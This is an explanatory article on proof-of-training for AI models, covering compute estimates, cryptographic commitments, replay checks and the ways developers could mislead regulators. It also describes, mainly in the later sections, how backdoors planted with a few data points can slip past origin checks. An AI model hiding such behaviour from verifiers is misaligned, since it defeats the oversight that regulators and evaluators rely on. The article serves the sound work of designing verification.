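# Proof of Training: Verifying How AI Models Were Trained, and Whether Regulators and Evaluators Use It

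## Training runs, training compute and the tools of proof

A proof of training is evidence that an AI developer can use to convince an outsider of specific facts about how it trained a model, together with a procedure for checking that evidence. These facts may concern the amount of computation, the data, the training procedure, or which model the training produced. The outsider, or verifier, could be a regulator, an auditor, an evaluator of AI systems or another state. Researchers have proposed designs since 2021, and most combine ordinary training records with a few tools from cryptography and hardware security.

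### What happens in a training run

A language model is a large formula that takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives a probability for each token that might come next. Its output depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024 and documented in unusual detail, has 405 billion weights.

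Training usually starts from random weights and repeats the same kind of step. In the forward pass, the software runs a batch of text from the training data through the model. A loss function then measures how far the model's probabilities were from the tokens that actually came next. In the backward pass, the software computes the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change with a small change in each weight. An optimiser then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss, and the next step starts from the new weights.

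The result of each training step depends on the weights left by the previous step, the batch, settings such as the learning rate (which governs how far the weights move), and any random numbers the software drew. An outsider who has all of these can repeat the step and compare the results.

Llama 3.1 405B was trained in a long chain of steps. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, reports that a batch held 4 million tokens at the start and 16 million for most of the run, and that the team planned the learning rate over 1.2 million steps. Training ran on up to 16,000 H100s, NVIDIA's data-centre chips of that generation. Failures are frequent with so many chips, and the team counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, 419 of them unexpected. Developers therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and other state from which they can resume training. A verifier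 could also examine these intermediate results.

The team also changed the data mixture during the run, adding more non-English and mathematical text and using less from sources it had come to consider low-quality. The final pre-trained weights are an average of several checkpoints, so no single training step produced them. A faithful record of such a run has to include these decisions as well as the training steps.

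Everything so far describes pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions and reasons through problems. The Llama 3.1 team used fairly simple post-training methods because it considered more complex reinforcement learning less stable and harder to scale. It trained the model on good example answers for 8,500 to 9,000 steps, then on pairs of answers where one was better than the other, and went through six rounds of this with fresh data.

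In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model generates the training data during the run, so the data do not exist beforehand. To check such a run, a verifier needs a record of the attempts, the scores, and the tools or simulated environments the model used.

### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, a floating-point operation, such as one addition or one multiplication of two decimal numbers. (FLOP/s, with the stroke, is a speed.)

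One way to estimate it starts from the model and the data. In the forward pass each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a token costs 2 FLOP per weight. The backward pass costs about twice that. Together they make 6 FLOP per weight per token, and the whole run costs

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives

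6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

the same figure that Meta reports.

The formula leaves out some computation, mainly in the part of the model that compares tokens with one another, which needs more compute as the text gets longer. The omission is small in this example: *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives a detailed figure of 4.06 × 10²⁵, about 6 percent more than the formula does. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights on each token, N is the number of active weights. With that adjustment, the formula is still in everyday use, and *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, calls it the standard approximation.

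The other estimate starts from the hardware:

C ≈ number of chips × running time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, which is well below 100 percent because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* model card, which also covers the larger sizes, lists 30.84 million chip-hours for the 405B model, or about 1.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. NVIDIA lists a peak of 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s for the H100 in BF16, the 16-bit number format for which Meta reports its utilisation. Meta's utilisation figure for its main configuration of 16,384 chips is 41 percent. Multiplying the chip-seconds by the peak speed and the utilisation gives about 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

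That is nearly a fifth above the first estimate. Restarts probably account for some of the gap, since Meta says only that useful training filled more than 90 percent of the elapsed time. The chip-hours may also include post-training.

The better method depends on who needs the estimate. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, prefers to count operations where it can, because the hardware method often requires a guess about utilisation. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50 percent utilisation as typical for large runs. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulators. Chip counts and running times reveal less about a developer's design than parameter and token counts do, and a cloud provider could confirm some of them.

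Neither formula specifies which computation to count. Erben and colleagues would count only computation that contributes directly to changes in the final weights. This excludes experiments that the developer abandoned and the computation another model used to write practice problems, though they concede that a recital of the EU's AI Act supports counting the computation used to generate synthetic data. The question is more pressing for reinforcement learning, because generating each token takes about 2N FLOP before any training on it begins. A run that generates many attempts and learns from few can therefore use far more computation than 6ND if D covers only the tokens it trained on.

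Post-training poses a different problem because it can use very little compute. Erben and colleagues calculated that training Tülu 405B, a model built on Llama 3.1, on preference pairs took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, some five orders of magnitude less than training the original model. They warn that such small additions can still substantially improve particular abilities. A check of total compute can therefore be accurate and still miss the stage of training that mattered most for a given risk.

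Rules count compute anyway because more compute has generally meant a more capable model, developers can estimate it before training begins, and the cost of large runs keeps small developers out of scope. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. But the figure comes from the developer. A regulator can ask for both estimates and check whether they agree, and Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold as a sign of non-compliance. They acknowledge that this comparison would not expose fraud, since the same developer supplies the inputs to both estimates. Honest estimates can also differ by a factor of two, so a small misstatement could go unnoticed.

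Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data* (2023) that an auditor who knew a model's training data could target tests much better, but that a developer asked to describe the data could lie.

### The tools of proof

A **hash** function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that produce the same string. The widely used function SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into a string that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" with a capital gives one that begins 185f8db3. Changing one weight in a many-gigabyte checkpoint would alter its hash just as thoroughly.

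A **commitment** uses a hash to fix a piece of information without revealing it. Suppose a developer wants to put on record today that a run will use 15 trillion tokens, but not disclose the number until next year. It joins the number to a long random string, hashes the result and publishes the hash. Next year it reveals the number and the string, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that the number hasn't changed. Without the random string, a rival could hash every plausible number until one matched. A commitment does not prove that the information is true, since a developer can commit to a false dataset as easily as to a real one.

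A **Merkle tree** commits a developer to many items at once and lets it reveal them one at a time. For example, a developer might have four files of training data, A, B, C and D. It hashes each file, hashes the hashes of A and B together, does the same for C and D, and then hashes those two results into a single value, the root, which it publishes. To prove later that C was among the files without revealing the others, it hands over C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. These two hashes are called the path. The verifier hashes C, hashes the result together with the hash of D, hashes the combined hash of A and B together with that result, and checks that the final value equals the published root.

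The path grows by only one hash each time the number of items doubles. If a developer made one entry for each of the 1.2 million planned steps of Llama 3.1 405B, a path would need 21 hashes, which is less than a kilobyte.

In a **random challenge**, the verifier checks a random sample of the developer's record instead of all of it. Suppose a developer has committed to a record of 1,000 segments, 100 of them fake, and the verifier then examines 30 chosen at random. The chance that all 30 are genuine is about 0.9³⁰, or 4 percent, so the verifier will probably catch the developer. The selection must come after the commitment, because a developer that knew it beforehand could do honest work on those 30 segments and invent the rest. Sampling is much better at finding widespread fraud than a single false entry. If only one of the 1,000 segments were fake, the same check would miss it 97 percent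 of the time.

A **zero-knowledge proof** shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball and suspects that they are identical. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they are, and brings them out again. A woman who can see the colours tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, he has good reason to believe that the balls differ, but he still does not know which one is red.

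Modern versions need no back-and-forth. The prover, here the developer, produces one short file that anyone can check with far less effort than repeating the computation. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues describe how this works for a finished model in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). A company publishes a hash of its secret weights, then proves that a particular answer came from exactly those weights. Most of the work falls on the prover. In one benchmark they cite, proofs took around a minute for simple networks with only 18 million parameters, and they judge the method several orders of magnitude too slow for the largest language models. These proofs cover only the use of a model, whereas a proof of training would also have to cover a backward pass and a weight update at every training step.

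**Hardware attestation** relies on trust in a chip instead of mathematics. Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, which isolates a program even from the machine's operating system. The chip can sign a statement that a program with a certain hash ran there and gave a certain output. For instance, a verifier who has read the source code of a token-counting program can compute its hash, compare it with the hash in the statement, and check the signature using information from the chip's manufacturer. If the hashes match and the signature is valid, the count came from that program rather than an altered copy.

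This is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but it requires more trust from the verifier. Allen and colleagues note that nothing in the technical design rules out false statements from a manufacturer working with a spy agency, and that the makers of recent server chips gave up some protection against physical attack for speed. Physical attack is a serious concern when the developer under inspection owns the building where the chips are.

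### Where the idea came from

The modern idea goes back to 2021, when Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning as a way to establish ownership of a model. Someone who claims to have trained it shows a series of checkpoints leading to it, and a verifier re-runs training between a few of them to see whether the results roughly match. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) turned this into a proposal for governments. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, developers would keep a training transcript (the data, settings and checkpoints of each run) that accounts for the snapshots, and chip-producing countries would track sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile chips. Later in 2023, Choi and colleagues, including Shavit, asked how to test a transcript and named the problem proof-of-training-data. It is harder than proof-of-learning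 because a developer hiding forbidden data may be willing to use more compute than the real training took, whereas proof-of-learning guards against someone who wants to use less. Their checks caught every attack then published against proof-of-learning and could add as little as 1.3 percent to the compute of the original run, but Choi and colleagues offered the method as a first proposal, without proven security.

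## What a proof of training claims and what it leaves open

Choi and colleagues designed their method for claims about data, but rules on AI development could require several other kinds. These differ in how much of a model's history a verifier has to see before accepting them.

| Claim | Exact statement |
|---|---|
| Origin | Procedure M, run on data D from starting weights W₀, produced the final weights W, within a stated numerical tolerance. |
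| Compute | The computation that contributed to W, counted by a stated rule, came to at most X FLOP. |
| Inclusion | Item d was in at least one batch that helped to produce W. |
| Exclusion | Item d was in none of the batches that helped to produce W. |
| Absent phase | No training step of a stated type, such as reinforcement learning, helped to produce W. |
| No other large run | In a stated period, the developer carried out no training run above X FLOP except those it declared. |

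Proving inclusion takes the least evidence, because one genuine training step that used the item is enough. An exclusion claim covers every step in the history of the weights, so a single hidden step can make it false.

Most zero-knowledge proofs of training make the claim of origin. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes existing protocols as proving that the final model came, step by step, from the training data and a random seed. A proof can also cover a single stage. The protocol in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) publishes fingerprints of the weights before and after fine-tuning, then proves that the fine-tuning used only permitted samples, skipped or reordered no updates, and kept to the declared settings. The proof does not cover how the starting weights were produced.

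*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) aimed to show that a party had spent the compute needed to obtain a model, which sets a minimum. A regulator enforcing a compute ceiling needs proof of a maximum, and unreported training would make that maximum false. In Shavit's example, a developer reports one long run as several short ones, each "initialised" with the final weights of the one before. The proposed remedy is to make every run start from random weights that the verifier can regenerate from a short seed. Post-training has to start from existing weights, so its transcript would need a link to the transcript of the run that produced them.

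The broadest exclusion claim is that a developer used no data beyond what it declared. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust for training data, points out that a developer could train on privately scraped data first and on the trust's data afterwards. A transcript that began at the second stage would be accurate but misleading. It is easier to check that one known document was excluded. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a logging system that answers queries about both inclusion and exclusion. But a hash lookup finds only exact text, so it would miss a translation or close paraphrase of a forbidden document.

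Claims that a phase did not occur depend on how the rule defines the phase. Shavit lists the fraction of steps trained by reinforcement learning among the properties a verifier could read from a transcript. But suppose a developer has a model attempt a million problems, keeps the answers that a grader scored highly, and trains on those with the ordinary next-token loss. Every training step looks like imitation of text, although the grader chose the text. A ban on reinforcement learning would need a definition that settles whether this counts. Limits on post-training compute raise the same question. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, one of which would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and, separately, post-training above 10²³ FLOP.

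A transcript of one model's training cannot show that an organisation used its chips for no other large run. One approach is to look for features of the workload itself. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a property that ordinary use of models naturally has and frontier training necessarily lacks. By demonstrating this property, a data centre could show that it was not doing frontier training without revealing what it was running.

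Some proofs certify a narrower fact about the training procedure. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews one that covers differentially private training, a way of protecting the people whose records are in the training data. The proof shows that each training step limited the influence of any single record and added the declared amount of random noise.

### The formal definition

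Choi and colleagues define proof-of-training-data as follows. A developer trains on an ordered dataset D\* with settings M\*, which include the model design, optimiser, loss function and random seeds. Training yields weights W\* and a witness J\*, the supporting evidence, which in their method is a series of checkpoints. The verifier applies a test V, and the protocol is valid if

Pr[V accepts (D\*, M\*, J\*, W\*)] ≥ 1 − δ₁

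and, for every false dataset D ≠ D\* that a forger could feasibly support with settings M and witness J,

Pr[V rejects (D, M, J, W\*)] ≥ 1 − δ₂

where δ₁ and δ₂ are both much smaller than 1/2. An honest developer almost always passes, and a developer that lies about its data almost always fails. The probabilities cover noise in the training hardware, the verifier's random choices and, in the second condition, the forger's.

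Both conditions concern the same weights W\*, so the forger's task is to find another history for a model that already exists. Choi and colleagues split the verifier's job into checking faithfulness and uniqueness. Faithfulness means detecting checkpoints that the reported training could not have produced. Uniqueness means that the developer cannot find a second dataset that really would lead to the same weights. Without a uniqueness rule, a developer could declare that W\* was its random starting point and that it did no training. The verifier could not catch this by replaying the transcript, because the transcript would contain no training steps.

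The definition is stricter than any practical test. D ≠ D\* holds even if the datasets differ by one document, but Choi and colleagues accept that an efficient verifier is nearly certain to miss a difference of a few items. Under Shavit's earlier definition, proof-of-training-transcript, a transcript counts as forged only if its data differ from the true data by at least a stated number of insertions and deletions, or its settings differ by at least a stated distance. Shavit also rates a protocol by the time the verifier needs and the minimum time a forger would need to have a stated chance of passing. A rule based on this version would have to specify those quantities. It would also cover a lie about settings, such as the learning rate, which the data-only definition does not treat as a forgery.

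### What a good protocol requires

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the four usual requirements for a cryptographic proof: completeness (true claims pass), soundness (false claims fail), zero knowledge (the proof reveals nothing except that the claim is true) and succinctness (checking the proof takes less work than the original computation).

Completeness is hard to achieve in practice because two runs of the same training code can diverge through small numerical differences in hardware. A verifier that requires an exact match may therefore reject an honest developer. Choi and colleagues allow for this with δ₁. Liu and Sharma record the compiled update program in a form that repeats exactly, and prove that, under their assumptions, every honest run passes.

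A soundness claim should state a bound on a cheat's chance of success. In Liu and Sharma's version, that bound depends on how many training steps are false. Their experiments re-ran 1 percent of steps. At that rate, replay would miss a single false step 99 percent of the time, and would miss all of 300 false steps with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. In a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, 300 steps are only 0.025 percent of the planned total, but at 16 million tokens a step they cover 4.8 billion tokens, and a developer could do a good deal of fine-tuning with fewer.

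Protocols also differ in which secrets they protect and from whom. Choi and colleagues assume a verifier that is allowed to see the data and weights and will keep them safe. Zero-knowledge proofs can hide both, but *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that they do not hide the training procedure, which is often a trade secret, because the public checking algorithm essentially encodes it. Liang and colleagues assume an auditor that might try to extract secrets but always reports the verdict correctly. The assumption of correct reporting could be hard to defend between rival states.

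A verifier that re-ran all the training would catch nearly any lie, but Choi and colleagues observe that a government doing this would spend as much on compute for audits as all AI developers combined. Shavit expects developers to comply much more readily if verification adds 1 percent overhead than if it adds 20 percent, and notes that in arms control very strict verification can make parties less willing to comply.

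### A record and a proof

Many systems that promise verifiable training produce a tamper-evident ledger. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so altering an old entry breaks every later link. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses such a ledger to support prices for training data, and states that the ledger shows that the record is intact but not that the computation was correct.

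A developer could log "step 500,000 used a batch of licensed books" while its chips train on something else, and the hashes would still match. Publishing the latest hash every evening would stop the developer from changing the entry later, but not from writing a false entry in the first place.

A record is worth more if someone other than the developer writes it. In *AIBoMGen* (2026), a prototype for small models, an engineer submits the model, data and settings to a platform, which trains the model and signs hashes of the inputs and outputs. An outsider can then check files against the signed hashes. This would stop an engineer from swapping the dataset afterwards, but the outsider has to trust whoever runs the platform.

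Replay adds a test, but only of what the record contains. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, trained small networks by reinforcement learning on simple control tasks, logged every action in a hash-linked ledger, and re-ran the logged actions in the simulated environment. An exact match shows that those actions lead to those results. It does not recover the sequence of weights or the gradients, and Liu adds that it cannot establish that the recorder was honest. A developer could attach an accurate log of one agent's actions to another agent's weights.

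A record becomes a proof when it is linked to the computation that took place and can be put to a test that a false record would probably fail. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, handles the link and the test separately. Network taps capture traffic and commit to it, and a later check re-runs random samples in an isolated facility. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) likewise describes its output as raw evidence of compute use that later checks need.

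### Ownership, membership tests and evaluations

"Proof of training" also has another meaning. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for evidence that helps a court or patent office decide who owns a model. In that setting, the honest party has the training record, while the thief has the stolen weights and must invent a record to match. In a regulatory dispute, the suspect wants to hide the true record. Because the suspect trained the model and holds that record, it is much better placed than a thief to forge a false one.

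The test that Chang and colleagues propose shows how much the two problems differ. The verifier takes each claimant's checkpoints and synthesises data that would move a model's weights along a similar path. It trains fresh models on the synthetic data, measures their accuracy, and awards ownership to the claimant whose checkpoints give the best result. The method never examines the real training data. This helps privacy, but it means a regulator can't use the method to find out what those data were. The method also ranks rival claimants, and a regulator usually has only one. *PoLO* (2025) treats proof of the training work and proof of ownership as separate claims, and tries to prove both with a chain of watermarks.

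A proof of inference takes the weights as given and does not show how they were trained. Some outsiders have tried to establish facts about training from the finished model alone. Membership inference tests whether a model behaves as if it had seen an item, for example by assigning it an unusually low loss. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* (2024) that this is statistically unsound as proof. An accuser has to show that the test would rarely give a positive result for a model that had not trained on the item. That requires comparison models trained without the item, but nobody outside the developer knows the exact training set or can afford to retrain a large model.

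Zhang and colleagues suggest three sound alternatives: planted "canary" data, watermarked data, and extraction of the data from the model. Canaries are sound because they are chosen at random. An author can randomly pick one of a million equally plausible strings, publish it with a book, and later check how a model ranks all million, without the developer's help. If the model wasn't trained on the book, the published string has only a one-in-a-million chance of ranking first. But a canary can only support a claim that data was included, since a model may train on a string and show no trace of it.

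Safety evaluations measure what a model does. zkLLMPoT proves this kind of result, although its name stands for a zero-knowledge proof of training. The auditor chooses a measure, such as loss on a set of texts or a score for refusing harmful requests. The developer commits to its weights before the auditor reveals the test sequences, so it cannot tune the model to them. It then proves that the committed weights achieve a particular score on those sequences. Producing the certificate takes the same amount of work however long training took, because the proof includes no training steps, as Liang and colleagues state. A developer that had copied the weights from a rival could obtain the same certificate.

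### Hard cases

If a developer proves the origin of a model, then trains it for another day and releases the result, the proof is still valid for the old weights but doesn't cover the new ones. Even a day of post-training with little compute could change the behaviour that the regulator cared about, so someone has to check that the weights in use are the ones in the proof.

A plain comparison of hashes would be too strict for that. Companies often round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it costs less to run, which changes the hash without any training. Liang and colleagues prove their results for a rounded copy. A narrow definition of training can also exclude an honest pre-training run. For example, a verifier that accepts only gradient steps would reject the averaged weights of Llama 3.1 405B. The procedure in the claim therefore has to include averaging, and a rule would need to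 list the changes a model may undergo without a new proof.

**Distillation.** In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Suppose a student with 8 billion parameters trains on a trillion tokens written by Llama 3.1 405B. Three answers to "how much compute?" are available:

- the student's own training took 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹² ≈ 4.8 × 10²² FLOP;
- writing the text took about 2 × (405 × 10⁹) × 10¹² ≈ 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP, some 17 times as much;
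- training the teacher took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Under a ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the student is legal if the count includes only the first item or the first two, and far over the limit if it includes the teacher. A proof can establish each figure, but not which ones count toward the limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists distillation, along with fine-tuning and splitting a run across reporting boundaries, among the threshold workarounds that the EU, the United Kingdom and the former US reporting rules had no independent technical means to detect.

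**Data from a second model.** Proving that a model was not trained on certain data does not rule out that the data influenced it through another model. A developer can truthfully prove that none of its batches contained a set of virology papers, even if they contained textbook questions written by a second model trained on those papers. To close this gap, the claim would have to cover the training data of every model that wrote or selected the text, and those models may belong to other companies. Reinforcement learning has the same problem with graders, because their scores shape the weights but their training data does not appear in the transcript. Reinforcement learning also falls outside the method of Choi and colleagues, whose defence of uniqueness needs a dataset fixed before training starts. They exclude schemes that train several models together for the same reason.

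**Unreported training runs.** A developer can give a complete and correct proof of how it trained model A while training model B in secret. Shavit says that companies that voluntarily published hashed transcripts would not thereby show that they hadn't trained undisclosed models as well. A proof can also leave much of a cluster's compute unexplained. A cluster of 16,384 chips offers about 144 million chip-hours a year, and Llama 3.1 405B took 31 million, so a perfect proof of that run would explain about a fifth of the cluster's annual capacity. Checking the rest is a task for compute accounting. If the developer then offers B to the public under A's name, the problem is the same as in further training, because the weights in use are not the ones in the proof.

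### From training facts to capability and risk

Policymakers want to know about training mostly because of what it might imply about danger. The usual inference runs from "trained with X FLOP" to "has capability Y" and on to "poses risk Z". Written out, it needs at least five premises:

1. The run that produced weights W used X FLOP.
2. The model in use has weights W, and its abilities owe nothing important to computation outside the count.
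3. Models trained with X FLOP generally have capability Y.
4. This model is not an exception.
5. Given who can use it and what safeguards surround it, a model with capability Y poses risk Z.

A proof of training can establish the first premise. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that this premise currently rests on self-reporting. A proof can establish part of the second if it comes with a check on the deployed weights and an agreed way of counting distillation. The other three premises are about how models behave and how people use them, so evidence about one training run cannot establish them.

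The third premise is weaker than the popularity of compute thresholds suggests. Models' average loss has fallen fairly regularly as training runs have grown, but Shavit noted in 2023 that this pattern could not reliably predict particular capabilities. The relation also changes over time, because better methods achieve better results with the same compute. Ansari considers three assumptions behind the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP problematic: that developers or others can reliably measure or report compute, that the threshold separates riskier systems from safer ones, and that it will stay useful as the field advances. A proof of training would help only with the first. Four of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* would prohibit training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and even perfect measurement would not resolve that thousandfold disagreement about where the danger begins.

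How much this matters depends on how the rule uses the compute figure. If crossing a threshold only triggers testing, a developer whose model is wrongly inferred to be risky loses some time and money, and the tests can correct the mistake. But if models below the threshold are exempt from testing, a mistaken inference about risk may go unnoticed. Verifying the figure could then make matters worse if officials treat proof of low compute as proof of low risk.

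Detailed knowledge of the training procedure also leaves a model's behaviour uncertain. Liu trained eight networks for each control task by the same method from different random seeds, then extracted simple rules from their logs, each of the form "in this situation, take this action". The rule sets overlapped substantially, but in new situations the networks chose the same action only 51.4 percent of the time, a rate indistinguishable from chance. These networks are tiny, and large language models may well be more consistent, but the experiment shows that networks can behave quite differently even when accounts of what training produced look similar.

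Hidden behaviour is an even harder problem. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their checks miss small additions to the training data and small direct changes to the weights, either of which could install a backdoor (behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger). Any test that tolerates numerical noise leaves room for deliberate changes of the same size. A model could therefore pass a check of its origin and still contain behaviour that did not come from its declared training.

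Verifying a claim about safety training likewise doesn't establish how the model behaves. Choi and colleagues designed one of their checks to expose developers who skip data they claim to have used, including data meant to make a model safer. Passing this check would be good evidence that the model trained on examples of refusing dangerous requests, but an evaluator would need access to the model to test whether it now refuses them.

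## Recording a training run and re-running parts of it

The most direct way to test a developer's account of a training run is to repeat some of the training and see whether it gives the recorded result. In proof-of-learning, a method Jia and colleagues published in 2021, the verifier repeats a few stretches between saved checkpoints, mainly those where the weights changed most.

Other researchers soon showed that a dishonest developer could forge early proof-of-learning records. Later designs fix more of the run in advance or compare the results more strictly. Several offer explicit guarantees under stated assumptions.

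### A replay protocol step by step

A replay protocol for a regulator could work as follows. The first two steps come from Choi and colleagues.

1. The developer hashes each item of training data, joins the hashes and a random number into one string, and hashes that string. The result is the seed of the run. Publishing it commits the developer to the data and to everything that follows from the seed.
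2. A public random-number generator turns the seed into the starting weights and the order in which the model will see the data. The developer sets aside the last items in that order and never trains on them.
3. The developer trains the model and saves a checkpoint at regular intervals. The training between two checkpoints is a segment.
4. The developer gives the verifier the hashes of all the checkpoints, which fixes the record.
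5. The verifier picks segments at random. For each one, the developer hands over the data and the checkpoints at both ends, perhaps only inside a secure cluster.
6. The verifier trains from the first checkpoint with the declared settings and compares the result with the second.

A checkpoint used to re-run part of training has to contain the weights and everything else the next step depends on. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists the optimiser's running averages, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the training data. If any of these is missing, an honest re-run can diverge from the recorded run.

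For the comparison in step 6, call the first checkpoint A, the recorded second checkpoint B, and the verifier's own result B′. Choi and colleagues use the measure

error = |B − B′| ÷ ½(|B − A| + |B′ − A|)

where the bars stand for the distance between two sets of weights. If the segment moved the weights by about 10 units and the two results lie 0.2 units apart, the error is 2 percent. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below a threshold. A low threshold fails some honest developers, and a high one passes some false segments.

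The seed ties the run to one dataset. Changing a single bit of the data produces a different seed, which gives unrelated starting weights and an unrelated data order. The verifier can regenerate both from the hashes and check that the developer used them. Choi and colleagues argue that a developer who wanted to pass off another dataset would need to find one whose seed fit the existing checkpoints, which is probably infeasible. The method also allows new data during a run, as long as the developer computes a new seed for each addition and each addition is large.

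### Testing every segment cheaply

Re-running is too expensive to do for more than a few segments, so Choi and colleagues added a test that the verifier can apply to all of them. Just after a model trains on a text, it usually predicts that text better than similar texts it has not seen, and the advantage then fades. They measure the advantage for an item d at a checkpoint W as

M(d, W) = average loss on the set-aside items − loss on d.

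In a genuine record, M for a segment's data jumps at the checkpoint that ends the segment. The verifier can check for this jump by running forward passes on about 1 percent of the data.

The same measurements put an upper bound on how much of the declared data the developer could have skipped. By definition, half of the set-aside items show a jump below that group's median. Skipped items should behave like set-aside ones, so half of them should also show a jump below that median. If only 10 percent of the items sampled from a segment do, the developer skipped at most about 20 percent of the segment.

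Choi and colleagues tried this on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, trained on 8.8 billion tokens. They simulated a developer that skipped 5, 50 or 95 percent of the declared data, and the test consistently distinguished even small omissions from honest training. The jump also appeared in open models of up to a billion parameters and was clearer in the larger ones, but it weakened near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

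But this test works only on data the verifier knows about. If a developer trains on extra, undeclared data, the declared items still show their jump. A large addition may still be detectable because it moves the weights unusually far. When Choi and colleagues added 50 percent more text of the same kind to one segment, or 5 percent more data consisting of computer code, the segment stood out and re-running it exposed the discrepancy. Smaller additions can escape both checks.

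### How many checks are enough

Suppose a share f of the steps in a record is false, and the verifier re-runs n steps chosen at random. Each one is genuine with probability 1 − f, so the chance of finding at least one false step is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The table applies this to a run of 1.2 million steps with 16 million tokens in each, roughly the plan for Llama 3.1 405B. The last row uses the exact calculation for a verifier that never picks the same step twice.

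| Share of steps that are false | Number of false steps | Tokens in those steps | Checks for a 99 percent chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12,000 | 192 billion | 459 |
| 0.1% | 1,200 | 19 billion | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 120 | 1.9 billion | about 46,000 |
| a single step | 1 | 16 million | 1,188,000 |

For a long training run, the number of checks needed depends on the share of false steps and barely on the length of the run. The 459 checks in the first row cover 0.04 percent of the steps. Sampling is therefore well suited to claims about the bulk of training, such as the total compute or the main sources of data.

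Random replay is poorly suited to checking claims about small amounts of data. A forbidden document of 5,000 tokens would fill a tiny part of one batch, and the verifier would have to re-run 99 percent of the training to have a 99 percent chance of reaching that batch. Yet *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that a few data points are enough to plant a backdoor. A regulator that wants to rule out a particular document therefore needs evidence from every step, and random replay can only supplement it.

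The formula also assumes that the verifier can check each step on its own, which requires a record of the state before that step. At two bytes per weight, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes, so saving them at every step would fill nearly an exabyte (a million terabytes). If the developer instead saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the run is divided into 1,200 segments. When the 120 false steps in the third row fall in 120 different segments, re-running 44 segments gives a 99 percent chance of detection. But a dishonest developer would presumably put all the false steps in one segment, and the verifier would then need to re-run 1,188 of the 1,200 segments for the same chance.

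Short runs are harder to check by sampling because even a few false steps can matter, and a small sample rarely finds them. Xia and colleagues calculate that ten random checks of a 200-step run would find a single false step 5 percent of the time, and at least one of ten false steps 41 percent of the time. Fine-tuning runs are often about this short.

### Why the same code can give different results

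Computers store decimal numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the answer. For example, a machine that keeps three digits rounds 100.4 to 100, so if it starts with 100 and adds 0.4 twice, it gets 100. If it first adds 0.4 and 0.4 to get 0.8, then adds that to 100, it rounds 100.8 to 101. Training involves an enormous number of long sums. A GPU splits each sum among thousands of parallel threads, and chips with different numbers of processing units split it differently.

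Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software, random seed and data order. Runs on the same type of GPU could match exactly, but runs on different types increasingly diverged. The resulting models can have similar overall accuracy but disagree on many individual predictions.

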